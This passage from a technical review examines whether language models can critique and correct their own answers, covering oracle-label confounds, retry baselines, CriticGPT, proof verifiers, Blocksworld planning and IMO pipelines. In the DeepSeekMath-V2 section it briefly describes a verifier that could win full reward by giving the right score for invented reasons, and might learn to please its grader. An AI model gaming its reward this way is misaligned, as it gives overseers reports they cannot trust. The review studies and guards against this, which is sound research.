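A finer approach is to decide for each answer separately whether to revise it. Zhang trained classifiers to predict, from features of the first answer, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers the classifier picked raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on a test of causal inference, revising every answer would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results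 as exploratory.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The formula describes what changed, but it doesn't show that reviewing the answer caused the change. A large gain can also come from an answer key, extra attempts or a better prompt.

Take Haiku's 400 answers again, and suppose the harness had used the answer key to send back only the wrong ones. The 140 right answers would have been safe, and the same 51 repairs would have brought the total to 191, or 47.8%. A loss of half a point becomes a gain of almost 13 points, although the model revises no better than before. In the formula, the answer key sets *k* to 0:

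a′ = a + (1 − a)r

Neither 1 − a nor *r* can be negative, so accuracy cannot fall in any round, however poor the reviser. At Haiku's correction rate, the fixed-rate model predicts that accuracy would reach 78% after five rounds, instead of staying around 34%. On yes-or-no questions, a program that flips every answer marked wrong would score 100% after one round without reading the questions.

If an oracle label decides when to stop revising, the result doesn't show how revision would perform without the answer key. When Huang and colleagues used the known answers to stop revision once an answer was right, GPT-4 rose from 191 right answers to 195. Without that guidance, it fell to 183. The guided procedure could not change a right answer, so the gain consists of exactly four corrected errors.

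The rule is different when correctness can be checked in actual use. A coding agent may have reliable tests, for example, and a harness can fairly stop once they pass. But the comparison agent must then get the same tests and the same number of trials. An agent with a 50% chance of fixing any given bug on each trial would, by the pass@k formula, fix 87.5% of bugs within three independent trials without any reflection. A study that compared one plain trial with three trials linked by written reflections could therefore credit the reflections with a gain that came from retrying.

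Comparing reflection with a retry baseline removes this false gain. Researchers have to run the baseline, as *VRL-Bench* does, rather than calculate it, because a calculation like this one usually overestimates how well plain retries do. An agent is more likely to fail on a bug it has already failed on than on an average one. Reflection has helped if the agent solves more of the failed tasks with it than by starting afresh.

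Within a single trial, revision should be compared with an equal number of fresh answers. Huang and colleagues tested a debate on GSM8K in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revised them over two rounds. The debate scored 83.0%, about six points above a single answer, but it used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine fresh answers scored 88.2%. Even with equal numbers of responses, the amount of computation can differ, since a review may be much longer than a fresh answer. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask for baselines that use a comparable amount of computation.

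Mistral's satisfiability result holds up fairly well against a baseline with the same number of calls. The revision procedure made two calls per formula, so the baseline is two fresh answers and a program that keeps whichever one satisfies the formula. If fresh answers were right 34.6% of the time on average, at least one of the two would be right for at most 57% of formulas (1 − 0.654² = 0.572). Revision reached 65.0% without a checking program, so the extra attempt alone does not explain the gain, although the revision may have used more text.

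The remaining control is a first prompt that gives the model as much information as the revision prompts do. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to use 20 to 30 given words, but the original first prompt did not make clear that it had to use all of them. The loop raised the share used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words in a single call. Running the loop on those drafts lowered the share to 75.1%.

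A low starting score can also be a sign that the first prompt was poor. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on GSM8K in Zhang's experiment, whereas Huang and colleagues measured 62% for a larger but older Llama model. A better first prompt might have produced some of the 337 extra correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave after revision.

Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no task information, labels or constraints missing from the first prompt. For satisfiability, however, the revision prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one, while the first prompt included only an instruction to find an assignment that satisfied them all. The added instruction supplies a method, though no hint about the answer. To measure how much of Mistral's 30-point gain came from revising, researchers would have to give the same instruction before the first answer.

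## Critique: can a model find what is wrong with an answer?

The critique that comes before a revision step partly determines how many answers the step repairs and how many it breaks. A critique that misses an error doesn't prompt the model to fix it, and one that reports a nonexistent error may lead the model to change something that was right. A good critic has to judge whether an answer is right, locate any error, and explain it well enough for the model or a person to fix it. A critic can have one of these abilities without the others.

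Suppose a critic reviews the patch that moves Django's cutoff to 50. The verdict "wrong" is correct but doesn't tell the model what to fix. Naming the line that contains the cutoff is more helpful, though the model may respond by trying another number. A useful critique would explain that no fixed cutoff can work, because the rule depends on the current year. A critic might also reject the patch for misreading "94", even though the patch correctly reads it as 1994. A test that scored only verdicts would still count that critic as correct.

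### Why checking might be easier than producing

Boolean satisfiability is the clearest case. A formula with 20 variables has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible assignments of true and false, and finding one that works may take a long search. Checking a given assignment takes a single pass through the clauses, and one failed clause proves it wrong. If checking is easier than producing, a model should be able to catch some of its own mistakes and improve its answers. That conclusion needs four premises:

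1. Checking an answer to the task takes less work than producing one.
2. The model can do the checking reliably.
3. The model did not already do the same checking while it wrote the answer.
4. Once the model knows about an error, it can produce something better.

The first premise holds for satisfiability, sudoku and other tasks with explicit constraints, such as writing a sentence that contains 20 given words. It is weaker for arithmetic, where the usual way to check a sum is to add the numbers again. It may fail for open-ended questions, such as Saunders and colleagues' example of how to solve climate change. Judging an answer to that question raises economic questions, which may in turn require climate predictions. Open-ended work may also lack an agreed standard. In their study of summaries, people who compared critiques agreed on which was better only about 75% of the time.

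The second premise depends on the model as well as the task. A short program can check a sudoku grid, but a language model may make mistakes when following the same steps. The third premise is least likely to hold for reasoning models, which often check their work before they answer. Whether the fourth holds depends on the error. A model that finds a failed clause can break another clause when it flips a variable to satisfy the first.

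### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the claim that checking is easier into something they could measure. They had a model write 128 answers to each question and score every answer, then kept only those with high scores. The generation–verification gap is the rise in accuracy that this filtering produces:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

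Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that scores them, and J is average accuracy. The term f[w(û_g)] is f's answers, weighted according to g's scores. In self-critique, f and g are the same model. If 4 of 10 answers are right and the model keeps 5, of which 3 are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. A gap of zero means the scores did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The gap measures only judging, because answers can be filtered without locating errors or identifying their causes.

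Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy on 288 small sudoku puzzles from 8.8% to 25.8%. Three smaller models from the same family had gaps of almost zero, even though checking a sudoku grid is simple. But most mid-sized models had a positive gap on maths problems. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen maths checking in their training data but not sudoku checking. If so, the first premise holds for sudoku but the second fails for most models.

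On trivia questions, no Qwen2 model had a gap of even one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that checking an answer cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer themselves. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern on real facts. They were poor at both recognising and stating facts with very little coverage, such as old lottery numbers, and good at both when facts had a lot of coverage, such as recent stock index prices. When coverage was moderate, they could recognise facts that they could not state.

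These findings are compatible because the tests used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied theirs, while Song and colleagues used answers that the model had produced itself and presumably found plausible, which are the kind it judges in self-critique. Davidson and colleagues also found that when further training replaced a fact, models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct alongside the new one, so as critics they would approve outdated answers.

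### Early tests of finding and explaining errors

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model could write answers, judge them and critique them. To measure judging, they sampled two answers and kept the one the model rated less likely to have a flaw. To measure critiquing, they had the model critique both answers and kept the one with the less serious flaw. They counted a flaw only if a person confirmed it or, on tasks with known answers, a program did.

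Judging worked better than critiquing on summaries and satisfiability problems. On summaries, the models could sometimes pick the better answer without being able to say what was wrong with the other, and larger models did not close this gap. A judge may be able to use superficial cues, such as the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws.

Critiquing worked better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. But the test may have favoured the critic, because it could guess at an error and the program would check the guess. An agent that reviews its own work usually has nothing that rejects its wrong guesses.

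Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and labelled the first wrong step, if any, in each. A solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. In one, the model left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step but still ended with the right list. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the labels. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of solutions. The more questions the researchers asked about each solution, the more often models reported errors in solutions that had none.

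Next, they gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error. The harness kept the steps before it, sampled a different version of the faulty step and let the model continue from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the harness restarted from a random step. The model could often fix an error without being told what was wrong.

The procedure also changed as many as 11% of the right answers to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on one task, keeping track of shuffled objects, it would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for a model that starts at 99%. The procedure can therefore make an accurate model less accurate, even with perfect information about where the errors are.

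Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Contrast*, looked at the feedback itself. On GSM8K maths problems, a model that reviewed its own answers repaired 48 wrong ones, failed to repair 269 and broke 52 right ones. The researchers had the model evaluate each answer several times and read what it wrote:

| Feedback over repeated evaluations | Wrong, stayed wrong (269) | Wrong, then right (48) | Right, then wrong (52) |
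|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently identified the real error | 0.4% | 43.3% | 0% |
| Mostly named a specific but false error | 0.8% | 0% | 31.1% |
| Changed from one evaluation to the next | 45.3% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Found nothing to revise | 53.5% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

These shares imply that the model consistently identified the real error in about 22 cases and repaired the answer in 21 of them. This supports Tyen and colleagues' conclusion that finding the error is the main obstacle, although the easiest errors to find may also be the easiest to fix. Nearly half of the successful repairs followed inconsistent feedback, so some may have resulted more from a second attempt than from a good critique.

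Comparing answers may be easier for a model than evaluating one alone. Zhang and colleagues had the model contrast two of its answers and turn the differences into a checklist for revision. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on GSM8K and by 2.5 points on another set of maths problems. When the model evaluated two answers without contrasting them, the gains were 0.1 and 0.8 points.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

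In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find faults in code. OpenAI paid reviewers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The reviewers then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT.

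In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and the code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT wrote that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass, and recommended a function that compares whole folder names. This critique contains a verdict, a location and an explanation that a programmer could act on.

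CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into the code than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and made trivial complaints far more often than the reviewers. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance was best. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

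An automatic revision loop has no person to dismiss false complaints, so the model may rewrite working code to fix a bug that doesn't exist. CriticGPT's success in assisting people is therefore weak evidence that it would help an agent working alone. The code in these tests was also short, and the inserted bugs may differ from those that models produce naturally.

### Training a critic to give true reasons

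If training rewards only the verdict, a critic can learn to give the right verdict for false reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with a model that verifies mathematical proofs. The verifier lists a proof's faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its reward in training was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score and s is an expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist.

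The researchers trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to grade whether the faults the verifier listed were real and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this grade. The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also produced these grades, part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. Even so, the result suggests that a critic's explanations can improve without making its verdicts less accurate.

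They also trained the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work. Before this training, when it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. If the model writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect, it gets a reward of 0, but if it accurately describes the flaws, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model's best strategy is to find and fix flaws before finishing.

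The trained model's proofs scored higher on the team's own verifier as the team allowed more rounds of revision, up to seven. In a much larger search, with 64 starting proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded those proofs, so this result is stronger evidence than the verifier's scores that a model can learn to assess its own work well enough to improve it.

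### Critique of steps or of the final answer

Tyen and colleagues' results suggest that a critique should point to a particular step. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by having the same critic comment either on each step or only on the final answer. Critique of each step scored higher on all three tests:

| Test | Critique of the final answer | Critique of each step | Majority vote over five answers, no critic |
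|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 86.4% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| Competition maths | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Programming problems | 37.9% | 50.0% | 41.7% |

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Chen ran each condition once and reported step-level critique at whichever number of rounds scored best. The maths test has only 30 problems, so the ten-point lead on it amounts to three problems.

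Chen's largest gain is also doubtful. On the maths test, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 26.7% alone and 90.0% with step-level critique, but a majority vote over five answers scored almost as well without a critic. Even the vote's score looks too high, because a right answer normally needs at least two of the five votes to win, so voting could raise 26.7% by a factor of at most 2.5, to 67%. The single-answer score therefore probably came from different conditions, and the 63-point difference is not a reliable measure of what critique added.

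Step-level critique also lowered some strong models' scores. Nemotron-3-Super scored 90.2% on the maths test without critiques, but no more than 80.0% with critiques from GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.1 scored 92.7% when it answered the questions itself.

### Who should be the critic?

A harness can have the model review its answer in the same context, or send the answer to a fresh copy of the model or to a different model. In the same context, the model rereads the reasoning that led to its mistake and may continue it. This could explain why Shao and colleagues' proof writer approved proofs that the separate verifier rejected. But the verifier also had special training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh context.

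A separate prompt does not necessarily make a model stricter. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score for every model was 10. They call this self-bias, but the models might score other writers' answers just as generously. Models also do not always prefer their own work, as Davidson and colleagues cite research in which models preferred the outputs of stronger models.

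A fresh critic also needs enough of the original work. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Its critic reviews an attempt and then writes a new answer. Before this step, at least one of five parallel attempts was right on 39.4% of questions. That rose to 40.4% when the critic was given only the final answer, 42.0% with a summary of the reasoning, and 43.2% with that summary plus a list of points to improve. The gains are 5, 13 and 19 questions, and another attempt without a critique might have produced some of them.

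Another option is to give copies of one model different roles. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Reflexion's written reflections often repeated the agent's original mistake. On a task about adding the squares of odd numbers, one reflection wrongly described the goal as doubling a difference. *MAR* replaced the single reflection with a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 playing roles such as a sceptic and a strict logician. Accuracy rose from 44% to 47% on 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from 76.4% to 82.6% on a programming test.

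The debate needed about three times as many model calls. On the programming test it also allowed three trials, while the standard procedure allows two, so the extra trial may account for some of the gain. The debate began only after an outside check had marked an answer as a failure, so the critics did not have to judge whether the answer was wrong. In one case the check rejected "Stone Brewing Co." because the expected answer was "Stone Brewing". The critics had no real error to find, and after several rounds of their advice the agent ran out of actions without giving an answer.

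A more capable critic has a clearer advantage. When Song and colleagues varied the writer and the checker separately, the gap grew as the checker became stronger and shrank as the writer did, because a stronger writer's errors are harder to detect. But a stronger critic may also be able to do the task itself. On Chen's science questions, three of the four pairs of models never reached the score the critic got alone. A developer who can afford a stronger model as a critic should first test how well that model answers the question itself.

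## Self-correction without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without test results, a search tool or a second model, which makes it the strictest test of whether a second look helps. In 2023 and 2024, most researchers who ruled out hidden outside help found that it lowered accuracy or changed it little. Since 2025, others have reported large gains, in one case from 50% to 89% of planning problems solved. The later studies mostly used newer models, but they also used different tasks and more detailed prompts, so both sets of results can be right.

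### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on question sets where earlier researchers had reported gains. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Their review prompt told the model to find problems with its answer. They allowed up to two rounds of review and ran the test both with and without oracle labels, which stopped the review once the answer was correct.

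| | First answer | With oracle labels | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's scores come from samples of 200 questions, and the HotpotQA scores from 100.

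On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's gain with labels doesn't require reasoning. Each question has five options, so when the labels showed that GPT-3.5's answer was wrong, a program could try two of the other four at random and find the right one half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%. The same random guessing would have given GPT-4 91.0%, but it reached only 85.5%, probably because it often kept its wrong answer.

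Every score fell when the models corrected themselves without labels. GPT-3.5 dropped furthest on CommonsenseQA, to 38.1% after one round. Its wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems can lead it to switch from the right option to a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but its changes introduced more errors than they fixed. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

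Some of the changes fixed mistakes. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave nine bags and $18. After the review, it allowed for absences only once and gave the right answer, 12 bags and $24. In its critique, however, the model wrongly rejected the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which the problem states.

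Asking a model to find problems implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings. None of the three raised accuracy for GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 2, but the losses varied widely. When asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question, while Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5%.

Huang and colleagues also compared these methods with simpler ones, and the results undercut earlier claims. Majority voting beat debate, and a clearer first prompt beat the Self-Refine loop. They regard such a debate as a kind of vote in which the model chooses the winner, rather than a count of the answers. They still expected self-correction to work better for things like style and safety, where models can judge their own responses more accurately.

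### Mixed results in 2024

Repeatedly asking a model to review its answer can suggest that the answer was wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, avoided this by asking for only one round of review. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question and a critique of each answer, then gave a final answer after seeing all the answers and critiques. In a control condition, it saw the four answers without the critiques.

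The critiques improved answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Scored automatically for similarity to reference answers, single answers got 66.8, final answers without critiques got 60.7 and final answers with critiques got 72.8. On HotpotQA, the critiques made answers worse. People graded 1,000 of those answers and found 80.3% of single answers correct, compared with 80.8% of final answers without critiques and 76.2% with them. Final answers with and without critiques used the same number of candidate answers, so the differences between them come from the critiques and not from extra attempts.

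Automatic grading alone would have exaggerated the harm on HotpotQA. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 50.5% to 37.0%, but human graders found a much smaller drop, so most of the fall probably came from changes in wording rather than mistakes.

Li and colleagues also found that, without critiques, the model usually chose the final answer that most of the candidates gave. With critiques, it did so less often, which is harmful when the majority is right.

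Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research published up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown prompted self-correction working on general tasks under fair conditions. The studies that reported success had used answer keys or weak first prompts. *Reflexion*'s HotpotQA test generated feedback by comparing the model's answer with the known one. In *Constitutional AI*, the first prompt did not tell the model to avoid harm. Some of the worked examples in *Self-Refine*'s first-draft prompts had the wrong labels.

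They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer can be split into easy steps. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. They also found wide agreement that models can improve an answer when they get reliable feedback, which suggests that the main difficulty is judging the answer. If that is right, self-correction should work on tasks where a model can judge its answers by following simple rules.

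### Blocksworld in 2023 and 2025

Blocksworld is such a task. A robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A person or program can check a plan by going through the actions in order and keeping track of where the blocks are.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and then judge them in a separate prompt. When GPT-4 rejected a plan, it used its own feedback to write a new one, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 40 problems without this review and 55 with it. When a plan-checking program called VAL judged the plans instead, GPT-4 solved 88. As the judge, GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but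 also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that the extra attempts may explain some of the gain from 40 to 55.

They also varied the amount of detail in VAL's feedback. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when it received only a verdict of valid or invalid, and 43 when the feedback also identified the first error. Most of the benefit therefore came from a reliable verdict, which GPT-4 could not produce itself.

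Two years later, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, obtained much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their critique prompt contained the rules of the task and a procedure for checking each action:

1. Take the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Verify whether the current state meets them.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

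The model then had to conclude that the plan was correct, was wrong, or did not reach the goal. If it rejected the plan, it wrote another with all earlier plans and critiques in its context, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the first plan put block 3 on block 2 and later called for picking up block 2. The model's check stopped at that action. Its second plan included a step to lift block 3 out of the way first, but by then block 5 was on top of it, and the check stopped again. The third plan reached the goal after six actions but continued, and called for picking up a block from the table that was on another block. The model rejected that plan too.

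| Task | First plan | After self-critique | With VAL's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| The same with misleading names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Package deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Harder package deliveries | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Finding a way through locked rooms | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

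A majority vote over five critiques of each plan raised the first score further, from 85.5% to 89.3%. The model's most common error as a judge was still approving invalid plans, as with GPT-4, but this happened less often.

Extra attempts alone can't explain these gains. The harness graded only the last plan, so an extra plan helped only if the model rejected a bad plan and kept a good one. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gains came from judging plans and how much from repairing them. To separate the two, Bohnet and colleagues would have had to run the same critic on fresh plans written without the earlier critiques.

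The experiment also may not have met Kamoi and colleagues' standard of starting from the best draft the model could write. When planning, the model had to output only the plan, but when critiquing, it had to write out the state of the blocks after every action. It might have made fewer mistakes if it had also tracked the blocks this way while planning.

### Five models and six benchmarks

Stav and colleagues ran intrinsic self-correction on six benchmarks to compare tasks directly. Four rows of their results, the last from Humanity's Last Exam, show how much the gains varied.

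| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Expert-level questions | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

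Satisfiability stands out because the models improved a lot and, apart from Mistral, none changed more than one right answer to a wrong one across 234 formulas. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with retrying, but their scores allow a rough estimate. With two independent attempts and a program to recognise a valid assignment, Haiku would solve about 94% of the formulas, DeepSeek 95% and Flash Lite 85%. Each of the three came within three percentage points of its estimate by revising its answer without the program.

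On the expert-level questions, scores rose only slightly after revision, even though many answers changed. Haiku answered 22 of 200 questions correctly at first and 27 after revision, but only 5 of the original 22 were still right. If its second answers had been unrelated to its first, about three would have stayed right by chance. Haiku's review therefore did little to preserve its right answers, and the gain of five questions could easily be luck.

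The other three benchmarks were word games. In Codenames, the model gets three target words and three decoys, and must give a one-word clue that leads a guesser to the targets. The guesser gains a point for each target and loses one for each decoy. The revision instruction was to keep a good clue and replace a weak or risky one. Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

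This is over-revision, in which a model replaces answers that did not need replacing. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonsenseQA is a more extreme case. Frequent revision is not always harmful, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29, so the new clues must have been better on average than the old ones. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that the prompt may need changing.

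Small score differences in the word games may not reflect any effect of revision. In Wordle, where players guess a hidden five-letter word, Mistral's revision step changed 0.0% of its guesses, yet its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003, so the drop must have come from variation between runs.

### Benchmark averages and Olympiad proofs

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over multiple models. One method, RCI, was the source of most of the prompts that Huang and colleagues had tested. It changed accuracy by only 0.5 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA. Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 91.7%, but a single chain-of-thought answer scored 92.0%.

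The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions normally have four options and random guessing would score 25%. If the models saw those options, the first prompt or the grading probably lost some right answers, and part of the gain may come from recovering them. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its original scores on most tasks.

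Mathematical proofs are harder to check than Blocksworld plans, because no short list of rules covers every step. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, nevertheless reported strong results on them. (This is Yichen Huang, not Jie Huang, who led the 2023 experiments.) They used one model as both solver and verifier, with no tools:

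1. The model writes a solution under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. A verifier prompt has it check every step and list any critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews this list and deletes false complaints.
5. It revises the solution, which then returns to step 3.

The harness accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects a solution that keeps showing serious faults, and the procedure can restart from a new draft.

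With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For comparison, MathArena, an outside group, had each model write 32 solutions and choose its best one. The chosen solutions scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. MathArena later ran the procedure on a university competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% without it.

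The five-pass rule makes an unreliable verifier stricter. If the verifier caught an error only half the time, and each check were independent, the error would survive five checks about 3% of the time. The checks probably aren't independent, because the same model may overlook the same error repeatedly. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

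It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. The second step gave it another 32,768, so some of the benefit may come from finishing an incomplete solution. Huang and Yang did not test the procedure with individual steps removed, or compare it with a method that used the same amount of computation.

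### What separates the successes from the failures

The wording of the critique prompt has the most direct evidence, because Bohnet and colleagues changed it while keeping the model and the task the same. They removed one part after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems:

| Critique prompt | First plan | After up to ten rounds | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure and instruction to verify each action | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
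| Rules removed | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Three-step procedure also removed | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Instruction to verify each action also removed | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

The last version still told the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, but almost the whole gain disappeared. This is probably because the model approved bad plans too early with the shortest prompt. Writing and checking one plan takes two calls, and based on the number of calls, the model went through about three plans per problem with the full prompt and fewer than two with the shortest.

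The procedure for checking seems to matter more than the rules. Removing the rules lowered the score by about 5 points, and removing the procedure and the instruction to verify each action lowered it by about 17 more. This could explain GPT-4's poor judgement in 2023, since Valmeekam and colleagues' prompt stated the rules but not how to apply them. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini on problems in plain English, using a single example and critique prompts that Stechly and colleagues had written for an earlier study. Self-critique raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With an added instruction to reason step by step, self-critique raised it from 20.3% to 29.7%.

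A similar prompt for Django's date bug would have the model work out the right century for several two-digit years and compare each with what the patch returns. Nobody has shown that the approach also works for code in general, where the rules are often incomplete.

The evidence that checkable constraints help is weaker, because no one has varied them while keeping everything else the same. Stav and colleagues came closest. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 sub-tasks in BBEH on how easy its answers were to verify and how much reasoning it required. The rank correlation with average gain, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. Scores rose by 13.4 points on logic puzzles in which some speakers lie and fell by 4.3 on movie recommendations.

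The prompts could account for part of this. For BBEH, the first prompt was to act as a precise short-answer or multiple-choice engine, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. Accuracy on sub-tasks that require more reasoning would benefit from this change even if the model never found a mistake in its first answer. The correlations therefore fit the explanation based on checkable constraints but do not establish it.

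Checking an answer is also not enough if the model can't produce a better one. In the version of Blocksworld with misleading names, Gemini reached 37.8% with its own critiques and five votes, and only 37.3% with feedback from VAL, whose verdicts are always correct. Gemini's judgement was therefore not what limited it there.

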